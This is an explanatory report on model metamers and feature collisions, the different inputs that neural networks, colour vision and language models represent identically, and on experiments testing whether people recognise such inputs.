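# Model metamers and feature collisions: which different inputs a neural network treats as the same

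## When two different inputs count as the same

A model metamer is a synthetic image or sound to which a neural network responds almost exactly as it does to some natural image or sound. Feature collision is the more general term for two different inputs that share one internal representation in a network, exactly or within a stated tolerance. Researchers build such pairs to find out what a network ignores. People also ignore many differences between inputs, but not always the same ones. For example, a network can treat a photograph and a patch of what looks like static as the same, or represent two photographs very differently even though nobody could tell them apart.

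Vision scientists had the idea of a metamer long before anyone applied it to networks. It comes from the study of colour.

### Metamers in human vision

Light arriving at the eye has a spectrum, which is its power at each wavelength between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. The first step of vision discards most of that detail. Daytime colour vision depends on three classes of cone, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye, and each class absorbs some wavelengths more readily than others. Brainard and Stockman, in *Colorimetry*, compare a cone to a photon counter. Wavelength affects the chance that the cone absorbs a photon, but every absorbed photon has the same effect. A cone can therefore respond identically to a dim light that it absorbs well and a brighter light that it absorbs badly, so colour vision has to compare the outputs of the three classes.

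Let b be a list of the values of a light's spectrum at N wavelengths, and let R be a table of the sensitivities of the three cone classes, with three rows and N columns. The cone responses are the three numbers Rb. Two lights b and b′ look identical when Rb = Rb′, and they are metamers if their spectra differ. Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues (2024) give a simple example in *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*. Light at 580 nanometres looks yellow, and a mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres looks exactly the same when the balance is right.

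In the classic experiment, an observer looks at a field split in two. One half shows a test light, and the other shows a mixture of three "primary" lights with fixed wavelengths (645, 526 and 444 nanometres in one well-known data set). The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the halves match. A person with normal colour vision can match any light this way, with some provisos, such as sometimes having to add a primary to the test side instead. According to Smith and Pokorny's *Color Matching and Color Discrimination* (2003), the matched halves produce identical neural signals, and the observer cannot tell from their appearance which wavelengths are present.

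Scientists learned about the eye from matches of this kind before they could examine it directly. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues recount in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (2026) that Newton noticed that a mixture of wavelengths could look the same as a single one, and that the word "metamer" goes back to a 1919 chapter by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald. Colour matches led to the hypothesis that vision reduces a spectrum to three quantities, more than a century before experiments revealed the three classes of cone responsible. Researchers apply the same reasoning to neural networks when they find inputs that a network cannot distinguish and infer from them what it computes.

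Colour is also an example of how little we can learn from a match. The three cone responses predict which lights will look the same, but not how different two non-matching lights will look. Broderick and colleagues describe predicting that difference as a problem still under study.

Later researchers extended metamers to texture, hearing and peripheral vision, where people overlook changes that preserve certain local averages. The results there are less clear-cut than in colour. Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, found that people easily told real scenes from synthetic versions. An earlier experiment had suggested the two would match, but it had only compared synthetic images with each other.

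The meaning of "the same" has broadened. In *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) count a generated picture as a metamer if a participant, seeing it for a fifth of a second after a five-second gap, judges it to be the scene they viewed before. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) note in *MAME* that some studies require two stimuli to look alike, while others only require people to put them in the same category. This choice matters a good deal when researchers compare people with a network.

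### Stages, representations and distances

A neural network is a chain of functions, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces another. The first list is the input, which for an image is the brightness of every pixel in each colour channel. The last list is the output. In an image classifier, it holds one score per category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score. Training adjusts the functions' parameters until the network gives the right answer for most of a large set of labelled examples. Everything below concerns a trained network with fixed parameters.

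A stage is a layer or block of layers at which a researcher reads out the numbers, called activations. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the functions in order, the representation of an input x at stage k is

f_k(x) = g_k( … g₂(g₁(x)) … ).

Early stages lie near the input and late ones near the output. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) uses the same division, cutting a network at a chosen layer into a "representation map" from input to activations and a "task map" from activations to output. Researchers usually cut at the penultimate layer, the last stage before the classifier. People who mention a network's "features" or "embedding" without naming a layer usually mean the activations at this layer, which are a list of 2,048 numbers in ResNet50, a widely used image network.

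A representation is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the distance between two representations can be measured. The most common measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The review *Representational geometry* characterises a representation, in a brain area or a model, by the distances between all pairs of stimuli.

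A raw distance between activations is hard to interpret, because activations at one stage may be a hundred times larger than at another. When Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) synthesise a metamer in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they divide the distance by the size of the reference's activations. They judge the match by comparing it with the similarity between randomly chosen pairs of natural stimuli. Two inputs count as a collision only if their activations are far closer than those of such a pair.

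### Equivalence classes

Take one input x and collect every input that the network represents in the same way at stage k:

[x]_k = { x′ : f_k(x′) = f_k(x) }.

This is the equivalence class of x at stage k. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general definition for any function and describes the network as gluing pieces of its input space together. The name fits because "has the same representation as" is reflexive (every input matches itself), symmetric (if x matches y, y matches x) and transitive (if x matches y and y matches z, x matches z). Every possible input therefore belongs to exactly one class. Colour matching is also symmetric and transitive, and Brainard and Stockman list these properties as the first two of Grassmann's laws. A set of metameric lights is an equivalence class of a function with three outputs.

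An invariance is a change to the input that keeps it in the same equivalence class. Some invariances are desirable. A network that recognises dogs should discard the direction of the light and the dog's pose, and one that recognises words should discard much of what distinguishes one speaker's voice from another. Whether a large class is a fault therefore depends on which inputs it contains. Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, developed algorithms that trace these classes through the input space and step from one class to the next.

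A class can grow with depth but never shrink. If x and x′ have the same activations at stage k, stage k+1 receives the same numbers for both and must return the same result, as must every later stage. The converse fails because stage k+1 may give the same activations to inputs that had different activations at stage k. Broderick and colleagues apply the same argument to the visual system, where no later stage can distinguish two images that produce identical responses in every cell at an earlier one. In many modern networks, some connections skip layers, so information can bypass the point being measured and the argument can fail there. Feather and colleagues avoided this by measuring only at points where all such branches had rejoined.

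With real networks, nobody reaches exact equality, so inputs count as the same when they match within a tolerance. This weakens the theory in two ways. First, the relation is no longer transitive. Even if x is close enough to y and y is close enough to z, x and z may be too far apart to count as the same, so the inputs no longer divide into separate classes. Second, a small difference at one stage may grow at the next, so an approximate collision at stage k, unlike an exact one, doesn't guarantee matching outputs, and the outputs have to be checked.

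### Four sets around one input

People also have something like equivalence classes, but researchers have to ask them what they see because nobody can read all the activations of a human visual system. Feather and colleagues organise the comparison around a natural image or sound, called the reference, and four sets of stimuli that count as the same as the reference in some sense.

| | Strict sense of "same" | Loose sense of "same" |
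|---|---|---|
| People | They cannot tell it from the reference (human metamers) | They put it in the same category as the reference |
| Network | It has the reference's activations at stage k (model metamers) | It gets the reference's category at the output |

In each row, every input in the strict set is also in the loose one. People will recognize a dog in any picture they can't distinguish from a photograph of a dog, and the network will give the photograph's label to any input with the same activations at stage k. There is no such guarantee between the rows. Inputs that count as the same for people may count as different for the network, and the reverse can also happen.

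The network may treat stimuli as the same when people tell them apart. In the clearest case, a stimulus produces the same activations as the reference, but people do not recognise it as belonging to the reference's category, so it is in the network's strict set but outside people's loose set. The network may also give a different label to a stimulus that people cannot distinguish from the reference. Such stimuli are called adversarial examples when someone has searched for them deliberately. MIT News' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019) describes the two phenomena as complementary.

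Both definitions apply a strict standard to one party and a loose standard to the other, so examples that meet them are hard to explain away. Feather and colleagues considered requiring that a model metamer be indistinguishable from its reference to a human observer, as a colour metamer is, but judged that test too severe. A person comparing two images can use anything the visual system registers, including details that don't help name objects, while most networks have learned a single task. A network could ignore everything people ignore when naming objects and still fail the test. So the experimenters ask only whether people recognise the metamer. If people can't recognise it, they could certainly tell it from the reference, so the network would fail the severe test as well.

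Two imaginary networks show that neither mismatch implies the other. One copies its input to its output, so its only metamer for a photograph is the photograph itself, which people recognise. Feather and colleagues use this case to point out that passing their test proves little. Yet this network separates every pair of images that people cannot tell apart. The other network gives the same output for every input, so it never separates images that people merge, but it also merges all the images that people can tell apart. Repairing one mismatch may therefore not repair the other. Training a classifier to withstand adversarial examples brings more of the human metamers into its loose set, but Feather and colleagues observe that it is not obvious that this removes the network's own metamers from outside the human category.

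An ordinary model of vision can treat images that people can tell apart as the same, while distinguishing others that look the same to people. Broderick and colleagues studied models much simpler than a neural network. These models average a property of the image, such as brightness, over windows that widen with distance from the point of gaze. With small windows, a model keeps so much detail that all its metamers look the same to people, but it still distinguishes some images that people can't. With wider windows, the model treats those images as the same, but it may also do so for images that people can easily tell apart. If the model averages the wrong property, no window size makes its metamers match those of people.

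The constructions in this report approach the mismatches from different sides:

- Model metamers, which an experimenter usually grows from noise, probe whether the network merges what people separate.
- Feature adversaries start from one image and copy the representation of another through changes too small to see, so they expose both mismatches, the network separating the altered image from its original and merging it with a picture of something else.
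- Label-changing inputs alter what people see in an image while the network's output stays put, which is again a test for merging.
- Feature-collision poisons exploit the same double mismatch as feature adversaries, but the attacker plants the altered image in the training data to make the network misclassify a chosen test image.

### Why agreement on ordinary images settles neither question

Suppose a network and a person give the same label to every photograph in a large test set. Each agreement shows only that one photograph is in both loose sets. Finding the first mismatch requires a second input with the same representation as the photograph, and two photographs of different things hardly ever share a representation. Finding the second requires a near-copy of the photograph with changes that people cannot see, which test sets do not normally include. Perfect agreement is therefore compatible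 with almost any arrangement of the strict sets beyond the sampled images.

Colour vision gives an idea of how rarely ordinary samples contain a collision, even though metamers are easy to make for anyone who can mix lights freely. Morimoto and colleagues compared 20,132 measured surfaces, including flowers, fruit, skin, leaves and manufactured goods, after removing near-duplicates. In simulated natural lighting, an observer with three cone types could not distinguish about 12,700 of the roughly 203 million pairs at some tilt, or six in every hundred thousand. For observers with one common form of colour deficiency, the number rose to about 180,000, so the sets of inputs that humans treat as the same vary from person to person.

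Feather and colleagues compared how well people recognised the metamers of 26 visual models with how well the models did on conventional tests. One test was Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that mostly measure how accurately a model's activations predict recordings from visual areas of the brain. None of its correlations with recognisability was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Recognisability also had no significant correlation with accuracy on two benchmarks of unusual images, such as photographs with added snow or blur (−0.16 and −0.17).

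The Brain-Score result calls for some caution because the models' scores were fairly similar, which left little variation for a correlation to detect. Across 17 auditory models, the correlation between metamer recognition and prediction of brain scans was −0.06 for the auditory cortex as a whole, but 0.58 for the region that responds to speech, just short of significance after correction. The two may be related in that region. Even so, a high brain-prediction score on natural sounds or images would be a poor guide to which other inputs a particular model treats as the same.

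## Why networks give different inputs the same representation

Two lights with different spectra look the same when the matrix R of cone sensitivities maps the difference between their spectra to zero. Neural networks also multiply their inputs by matrices, and a network with three inputs is enough to show most of the reasons they give different inputs the same representation.

### A network small enough to check by hand

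A simple example is a network with one layer, f(x) = ReLU(Wx), where the matrix W has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the input x by W gives two numbers, the sum of the first two inputs and the third input unchanged. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, then keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks apply this function to every number a layer computes.

The inputs (3, 1, 2) and (0, 4, 2) both give (4, 2). They differ by (3, −3, 0), which is a multiple of (1, −1, 0). W sends all multiples of (1, −1, 0) to zero, and these multiples make up its null space. Adding one of them to an input does not change the output, so the equivalence class of (3, 1, 2) is the line of inputs whose first two numbers sum to 4 and whose third is 2.

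ReLU gives the same representation to more inputs. The inputs (−3, 1, 2) and (−9, 2, 2) have pre-activations (the values before ReLU) of (−2, 2) and (−7, 2). ReLU turns both into (0, 2), as it would with any other negative first value, so the inputs that produce (0, 2) form half a plane.

A network with two layers can also fold its input space. If the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) from a single number x, and the second adds them, the output is the absolute value of x. The inputs 3 and −3 therefore collide, although any small change to either changes the output.

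*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* proves that these are the only ways a network made of matrices and ReLUs can merge inputs. Such a network divides its input space into flat-sided regions, one for each pattern of active and inactive units, and within each region it applies one matrix and adds a constant. Two inputs collide either because they lie in the same region and its matrix has a null space, as in the first two examples, or because they lie in different regions whose outputs overlap, as with 3 and −3. In experiments on small classification problems, training reduced the total volume of the overlapping regions but tended to increase their number. Finding every overlap this way takes far too much computation for inputs as large as photographs.

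### Flat and steep directions

For a deep network, the Jacobian J takes the place of W. It is a table with one row per activation and one column per input number, and each entry is the rate at which that activation changes with that input. For a small change Δx,

f(x + Δx) ≈ f(x) + JΔx.

The null space of J contains the directions in which the representation stays the same, at least for small steps. In a ReLU network, it stays exactly the same at least until the input crosses into another region, where J changes. To go further without changing the representation, one has to recompute J and change direction, which is how the level-set paths in a later section are built.

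Steps in the other directions change the representation, and the singular values of J measure how fast. They are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks steps along certain perpendicular directions. In the small example, a step of length 1 along (1, 1, 0) moves the output by √2, and a step of length 1 along (0, 0, 1) moves it by 1. A small step can move the representation by at most the step's length times the largest singular value.

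A network can therefore differ from people in both ways around the same photograph. If the null space contains changes that people notice, the network treats images that look different to people as the same. The network also separates images that look nearly identical to people if they barely notice changes along a direction with a large singular value.

CaffeNet, an early deep image classifier, takes an input of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours, or 154,587 numbers, and its penultimate layer, FC7, has 4,096 activations. A matrix with 4,096 rows can respond to at most 4,096 independent directions, so there are at least 154,587 − 4,096 = 150,491 directions, 97 per cent of the total, in which a small change to the image leaves FC7 unchanged. Silent units can only increase this number. The first layer has 290,400 activations, more than the image has numbers, so this count does not guarantee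 any such directions there.

A more general theorem does not require small steps. No continuous function can map a space one-to-one into a space of fewer dimensions, and the usual image networks are continuous. The related Borsuk–Ulam theorem also shows where some of the collisions occur. For any photograph and any size of change, some pattern of that size gives the same FC7 activations whether one adds it to the photograph or subtracts it (ignoring the limits on pixel brightness).

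Human vision has a large null space too. If a spectrum is sampled at 301 wavelengths, 298 of the 301 independent directions of change have no effect on the cones' responses, a larger share than in CaffeNet. So the size of a network's null space doesn't show that the network differs from people. That depends on which changes have no effect in each, which only experiments can determine.

*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022) defines the length of a path through the input space as the length of the path that its outputs trace. A path along null directions therefore has length zero, and shrinking each set of inputs at distance zero from one another to a point leaves a smooth space. The class-tracing algorithm in Benfenati and Marta's second paper follows these zero-length paths, so it can miss part of a class when the network folds its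 input space. For example, the function x² gives 3 and −3 the same output, but on any path between them the output falls from 9 to 0 and rises again, so their distance is not zero. The quotient account still puts 3 and −3 in the same class because it groups inputs solely by whether their outputs are equal.

### What skip connections change

The rule that classes never shrink with depth can fail for measurements taken inside a block with a skip connection. Such a block computes h(x) from its input x and outputs x + h(x). Suppose h(x) and h(x′) are equal for two different inputs x and x′. Measuring only h would show a collision, but the block's outputs still differ by exactly x − x′, so the next block receives different values. A skip connection can also create a collision, if the difference between h(x) and h(x′) cancels the difference between x and x′.

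### The geometry of CLIP-type encoders

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, looked for flat and steep directions in CLIP, a model trained to give pictures and their captions similar representations. They calculated the singular values of the Jacobian for one image, moved the image along the corresponding directions and measured how fast the representation changed. The rates agreed with the singular values.

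They also took a starting image and a target image and changed the first by gradient descent to reduce

½ ‖f(x) − f(target)‖²,

half the squared distance between the two representations. With ImageBind, a related model that also handles sound and other inputs, this produced pictures that looked the same as the originals but had almost the representation of something else. The pixel differences were so faint that Salman and colleagues multiplied them by 50 to display them. ImageBind's own classifier, which they had not altered, put pictures with similar representations in the same class regardless of what they showed. The procedure worked on every image they tried.

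High dimension helps to explain why such small changes are enough. Moving a representation by a given distance takes an input change of that distance divided by the singular value, so directions with larger singular values need smaller changes. The change can also be spread over the whole picture. CLIP's usual input of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a change of length 1 spread evenly over them alters each by 1/388. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

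Salman and colleagues describe the input space as containing large flat pieces on which the representation is constant. Their matched images are stronger evidence for directions in which the representation changes steeply than for these flat pieces. Gradient descent reached the target's representation by moving the starting image a short way, which shows that two distant images can have nearly the same representation, but not that a flat path joins them. Salman and colleagues also call their linear description approximate, because transformers contain a softmax, a function that turns scores into weights and makes otherwise flat pieces curve. Such matches are also possible in networks with random weights, so they don't require training.

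### Exact and approximate collisions

ImageBind's matched representations were close but not equal, as in nearly all collisions that researchers find by searching. Matching within a tolerance is not transitive, and a chain of such matches can link any two images. If one photograph fades slowly into another, the representation changes continuously, so with enough intermediate images each one matches the next. Requiring transitivity would therefore put all images into a single class. An approximate class has to be defined around one reference input, as the set of inputs whose representations are within the tolerance of that input's representation.

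A small remaining difference may also carry all the information that matters. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two images reach a model as different lists of numbers, some decision rule can tell them apart perfectly by checking a number that differs, however small the difference. No similarity threshold can therefore guarantee that the distinction is lost. Each trained network has to be tested separately to see whether its stages actually use the difference.

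Some different digital images must have exactly the same representation when the representation has fewer bits than the image. A CaffeNet input with 8 bits per number takes 1,236,696 bits, while 4,096 activations at 32 bits each take 131,072, so there are far more possible images than possible representations. This argument provides no way to find two images that collide, and no reason to expect either one to look like anything recognizable.

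### Why language models can keep every prompt distinct

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chatbots, almost surely give different prompts different representations. This holds even though language models contain many parts that merge inputs, such as normalisation and averaging. Decoder-only transformers process a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a list of activations, or state, at each position. The theorem covers the last token's state, which determines the prediction of the next token.

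The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the model's parameters. It assumes that every component of the model is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that common choices such as the GELU activation function satisfy and ReLU does not. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a page has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one set of parameters that gives the prompts different states, for example by making the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial parameters therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same state.

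The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many prompts and the argument covers all pairs at once. It also holds after training, because a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the parameter space but cannot map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume, except in cases that have probability zero.

This does not contradict the theorem about fewer dimensions, which applies only to inputs that can vary continuously. For example, g(a, b) = a + √2·b maps two numbers to one. If a and b can be any real numbers, whole lines of inputs share the same output, but if they must be whole numbers, every pair gets a different output because √2 is irrational. Prompts are like the whole-number pairs because tokens are discrete. If someone fed a language model arbitrary vectors in place of its tokens, two positions would supply twice as many numbers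 as the last state holds, so some inputs would have to collide, but no two real prompts would.

Whether g keeps inputs distinct also depends on the weight. If √2 is replaced with 1, g gives (3, 1) and (0, 4) the same output, as the small network did. Random weights avoid such coincidences, but a person can choose weights that produce them. For example, Nikolaou and colleagues note that if two vocabulary items are assigned the same vector, swapping one for the other doesn't change the representation.

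Their searches found no collisions, which they defined as distances below one millionth. Across about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts, the smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. For two smaller models, they also appended every token in the vocabulary to each of ten prompts with very similar states and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Their inversion algorithm, given the states at every position, recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the theorem from states to next-token probabilities under the same assumptions.

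However, the theorem sets no minimum distance between the representations of different inputs. In the whole-number example, (41, 0) and (0, 29) give 41 and about 41.01, and larger numbers can give results that are arbitrarily close. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) had already proved a similar result for transformers. If a prompt ends in a long run of one token, adding another copy changes the last state less and less as the run grows, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance. At about 50 digits, Gemma 7B's states for a string of ones and for the same string with an extra one were almost too close for the computer's arithmetic to distinguish. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

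*TIDE* (2026) reports near-collisions of another kind. In a Llama model with a billion parameters, selected pairs of tokens had almost equal states through most layers, averaged over 250 template sentences. The paper attributes this to rare tokens receiving very little training, and numerical tokens were affected most. The pairs came from categories where near-collisions were expected, so they do not show how common near-collisions are.

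Rounding can turn near-collisions into exact ones. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested Llama and Qwen models on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. With activations rounded to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights. A model with rounded weights can still compute activations that differ slightly, whereas rounding the activations can make them identical. According to von Strauss, collisions cannot occur if the rounding step is smaller than δ/√d, where δ is the smallest distance between two states and d is the number of activations in each state.

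The theorem treats parameters and activations as real numbers, but von Strauss points out that actual training uses a finite grid of values, where the probability argument no longer strictly applies. The last state of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 4,096 numbers, usually stored at 16 bits each, for a total of 65,536 bits. Each token is one of about 128,000, which takes just under 17 bits to specify. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must produce exactly the same state. Random sampling has practically no chance of finding them, and von Strauss's measurements stopped at 512 tokens.

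To learn what a language model ignores, then, it is useful to measure how close the states of different prompts are and whether the difference affects later computation. Checking which prompts have identical states reveals almost nothing about what the model ignores.

### Exact collisions before the network begins

Cakiroglu and colleagues found exact collisions in image resizing, a step that involves no learning. Most vision-language models, which answer questions about images, resize each image first. The resizing software computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, using whole-number weights, so a whole-number pattern in the null space cancels out with no rounding error.

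The common bicubic method, for example, halves an image's width by computing each new pixel as a weighted sum of eight neighbouring pixels, with the weights −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, divided by 256. Adding the pattern (1, −3, 3, −1) to four adjacent pixels doesn't change the result, as long as the pattern starts at the right column. Where the pattern meets the four middle weights, the sum changes by 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0. Where it meets the first four, the sum changes by −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0, and the other overlaps also cancel. Repeating the pattern along selected rows, multiplied by 20, makes visible bands in the full-size image that vanish completely when the software shrinks it.

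Cakiroglu and colleagues used this to make pairs of images with different correct answers to the same question, such as one image with two bands and another with three. They built 45 pairs for three models, and in every pair, preprocessing turned the two images into arrays of numbers that were identical to the last bit. None of 147 control attempts produced identical arrays. They could compare the models' internal scores for the answer on 18 of the pairs, and the scores were exactly the same for both images.

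Null patterns exist for every such method of shrinking, but they may be too large to fit in an image, where two pixel values can differ by at most 255. For bicubic shrinking by a factor of 1.5, the smallest null pattern has an entry of at least 28 billion. Cakiroglu and colleagues checked 20 resizing configurations from released models and could construct collisions for 17, all with whole-number ratios. They showed that their construction cannot work for the other three, though rounding might still produce other kinds of collisions there.

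The theorem about these pairs extends the rule about depth to everything a model does afterwards. If two images produce the same numbers at some stage, and no later stage gets information from the image another way, every later computation receives the same input and gives each answer with the same probability. Since the correct answers are opposite, accuracy averaged over the pair is exactly one half. Longer reasoning, an instruction to look again, or a vote among many attempts cannot raise it. Only new information from the image can, such as a crop taken at higher resolution. The theorem also doesn't apply if a second branch processes the full image, unless the collision happens before the branches separate.

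Poor accuracy does not prove that a collision has occurred, because a model can also fail to use differences that are present in its input. On control pairs that the software had not shrunk, the model received different numbers, but its accuracy was still between 0.4975 and 0.5028. Nobody could distinguish this failure from a true collision by looking at the answers alone.

The pairs are also fragile and artificial. Recompressing an image as a JPEG can destroy the match, and the method doesn't work on models that accept images at their original size. The tested model would not shrink any of 200 benchmark images by a whole-number factor from their original size. Cakiroglu and colleagues resized the images to a suitable size and could then build pairs from 48, but the added marks were clearly legible in only 8. They did not estimate how many of a model's ordinary mistakes begin with information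 lost when images are shrunk.

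## Making model metamers and testing them on people

Somebody made the resizing patterns collide by working out by hand which weights cancel. Nobody can do that for a trained network with millions of weights, but a computer can search for an input that produces a chosen set of activations. Feather and colleagues made their model metamers this way, then asked people to name what they saw or heard, to find out whether inputs that a network treats as the same are also the same to a person.

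### The search, step by step

The experimenter runs the reference through a trained network and records every activation at a chosen stage as a list A. The search then starts from white noise, in which every pixel has its own random value. For images with brightness between 0 and 1, Feather and colleagues drew the values from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the starting image is a faintly speckled grey. They chose noise to avoid favouring any category of object and to sample the possible metamers as broadly as they could.

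The noise produces its own activations, A′. The aim is to reduce the error

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

which is the scaled distance described in the first section. In ordinary training, the computer calculates how an error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights. Here the weights stay fixed. The computer calculates how the error changes with each pixel and moves all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it fastest. It does this 24,000 times. For the first 3,000 steps, no step may be longer than 1 (measured as a Euclidean distance over the whole image), and the limit halves after every 3,000 steps, ending at 1/128. One metamer takes between five minutes and two hours, depending on the network and the stage, as Feather, Leclerc and colleagues note in *model_metamers_pytorch*, the code they released with the study.

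The three-input network from the previous section, which adds the first two inputs and passes on the third, shows what such a search does. The reference (3, 1, 2) gives A = (4, 2). If the starting noise is (0.1, 0.3, 0.2), its activations are (0.4, 0.2) and the error is 0.9. The first two inputs affect the output only through their sum, so every step changes both by the same amount. The search ends at (1.9, 2.1, 2), which has the same activations as the reference. The second input is still 0.2 larger than the first, as it was in the noise, because that difference does not affect the activations and the search never changes it.

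In a deep network, the directions that have no effect change from one image to the next, so the noise is not preserved as exactly. Still, no step moves the image along the directions that have no effect at the current image. This is probably one reason metamers from stages that discard a lot of information tend to look like static. It also makes the choice of starting point important, as the next section discusses.

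ReLU can stall the search. If the noise were (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the sum of the first two inputs would be −0.2, and ReLU would turn it into 0. Because ReLU is flat for negative values, small changes to these two inputs would not affect the output, so the search would leave them unchanged even though the target is 4. White noise sets many activations to zero in this way, and Feather and colleagues found such stages hard to match. They therefore calculated the pixel changes as if ReLU had a slope of 1 everywhere, but only at the stage they were matching. In the example, the sum then rises above 0, and the search ends at (1.8, 2.2, 2).

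If a metamer matches its reference at one stage, it also matches at every later stage, but the earlier stages don't have to match and usually don't. A late-stage metamer and its reference therefore produce different activations early in the network, just as they look different to people, and the difference in activations disappears by the matched stage.

Researchers who visualise networks often add a term to the error that favours smooth or natural-looking images. Feather and colleagues left such terms out of their main experiments. If a metamer looked like a dog because of such a term, it would not show that the network's own invariances resemble people's.

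### When a match is good enough

Because the match is never exact, the experimenters had to decide which results to accept. They compared the two lists of activations in three ways. Two were correlations, one between the activations themselves (Pearson) and one between their ranks (Spearman). The third was the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels,

SNR = 10 log₁₀( Σx² / Σ(x − y)² ),

where x stands for the reference's activations and y for the metamer's. This is the search error on another scale. An error of 0.1 corresponds to 20 decibels, and an error of 0.01 to 40. The correlations alone could let a bad match through. If every activation of the metamer were twice as large as the reference's, both correlations would be perfect, but the signal-to-noise ratio would be 0 decibels.

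The scores are hard to interpret on their own because two unrelated photographs can also have correlated activations. Feather and colleagues calculated the same measures for a million randomly chosen pairs of natural images or sounds, and kept a metamer only if it fell outside the range of these pairs on all three measures. Feather, Durango and colleagues had already compared metamers with random pairs in their first study of this kind, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). They explained that a fixed threshold would not work because the correlation between unrelated inputs varies with the network and the layer. A threshold that is strict for one network or layer could accept matches no better than chance in another. The comparison was crucial for a network with random weights.

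The network also had to give a metamer the same label as its reference. Some networks had no classifier, so the experimenters trained a linear one on top of them. Very few metamers met the first condition but failed the label condition.

The searches generally worked well. The average Spearman correlation at the network's final stage was above 0.99 for 209 of the 219 vision network stages used to generate metamers, and for all 127 speech network stages. Some stages were harder to match than others, but the quality of the match was at most weakly related to how well people recognised the metamers, so failed searches do not explain the results below.

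### Why people name the metamer instead of comparing it

Feather and colleagues asked people to name the metamers because a side-by-side comparison would have been too strict a test. We can use some notation to explain why naming is a fair test.

Suppose that human recognition depends on a representation like the one at stage k. A person's answer to an input x, written h(x), is then some function d of the activations there:

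h(x) = d(f_k(x)).

Any d must give the same answer for two inputs with the same activations. If a person sees a dog in the reference but not in the metamer, no such d exists, and the person's recognition cannot depend only on stage k. The experimenter can conclude this without knowing anything about d or measuring brain activity.

The argument strictly requires an exact match, since even a tiny remaining difference could distinguish the two inputs. But it would be strange if human recognition depended on differences far smaller than those between two randomly chosen photographs.

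Repeating the test at every stage also shows where the network's invariances start to differ from people's. A network whose invariances matched people's could still have late-stage metamers that look quite unlike their references. If the reference showed a dog, for instance, the metamer might show a different pose or coat, but people would recognise a dog in the metamers from every stage.

### The first experiments

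The 2019 study tested three image networks, VGG-19, Inception-V3 and ResNet-101-V2, all trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. The experimenters made metamers of 36 photographs from each of 16 broader categories, and 16 participants chose a category for each picture. Each participant classified ten examples from each combination of network and layer, for a total of 160 answers per combination.

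People recognised metamers from early layers well, but they no longer recognised those from the final layers of all three networks. Some early-layer metamers from Inception-V3 and ResNet-101-V2 had a visible grid pattern. Feather and colleagues suspected that this came from aliasing, which occurs when a network shrinks its activations by skipping values without smoothing them first, turning fine detail into false coarse detail.

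In the sound experiments, participants heard a short clip of speech and chose the word in the middle from 587 options. MIT News quotes Feather as saying that this was easy with natural recordings and hard with many of the metamers. The five networks all took their input from a fixed model of the ear with 171 frequency filters. One was a conventional network trained to recognise words, and its metamers quickly became unrecognisable at deeper layers.

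The other four networks shared a design that smooths activations before shrinking them, and differed only in their training. When a network with this design was trained on the same word task as the conventional network, its metamers were easier to recognise, as expected if aliasing was part of the problem.

People could recognise the words in metamers from every convolutional layer of the version with random weights, and failed only with those from the fully connected layer near the top. So most of the layers discarded the words only after the network was trained. The size of a network's layers limits what they can preserve, but here training determined much of what they lost.

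The information the network loses also depends on its task. The training clips mixed speech with other sounds from AudioSet, a collection of labelled recordings. One version learned to name the background sounds instead of the words, and people stopped recognising the words in its metamers at an earlier layer. This is hardly a fault, because identifying the background doesn't require information about the words. Another version learned both tasks, and its metamers were no harder to recognise than those of the network trained on words alone. To keep differences in accuracy from confusing these comparisons, the experimenters stopped training when the networks reached a set score on each task (57 per cent correct for words).

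None of these changes made metamers from the deepest layers recognisable.

### Ten vision networks and two speech networks

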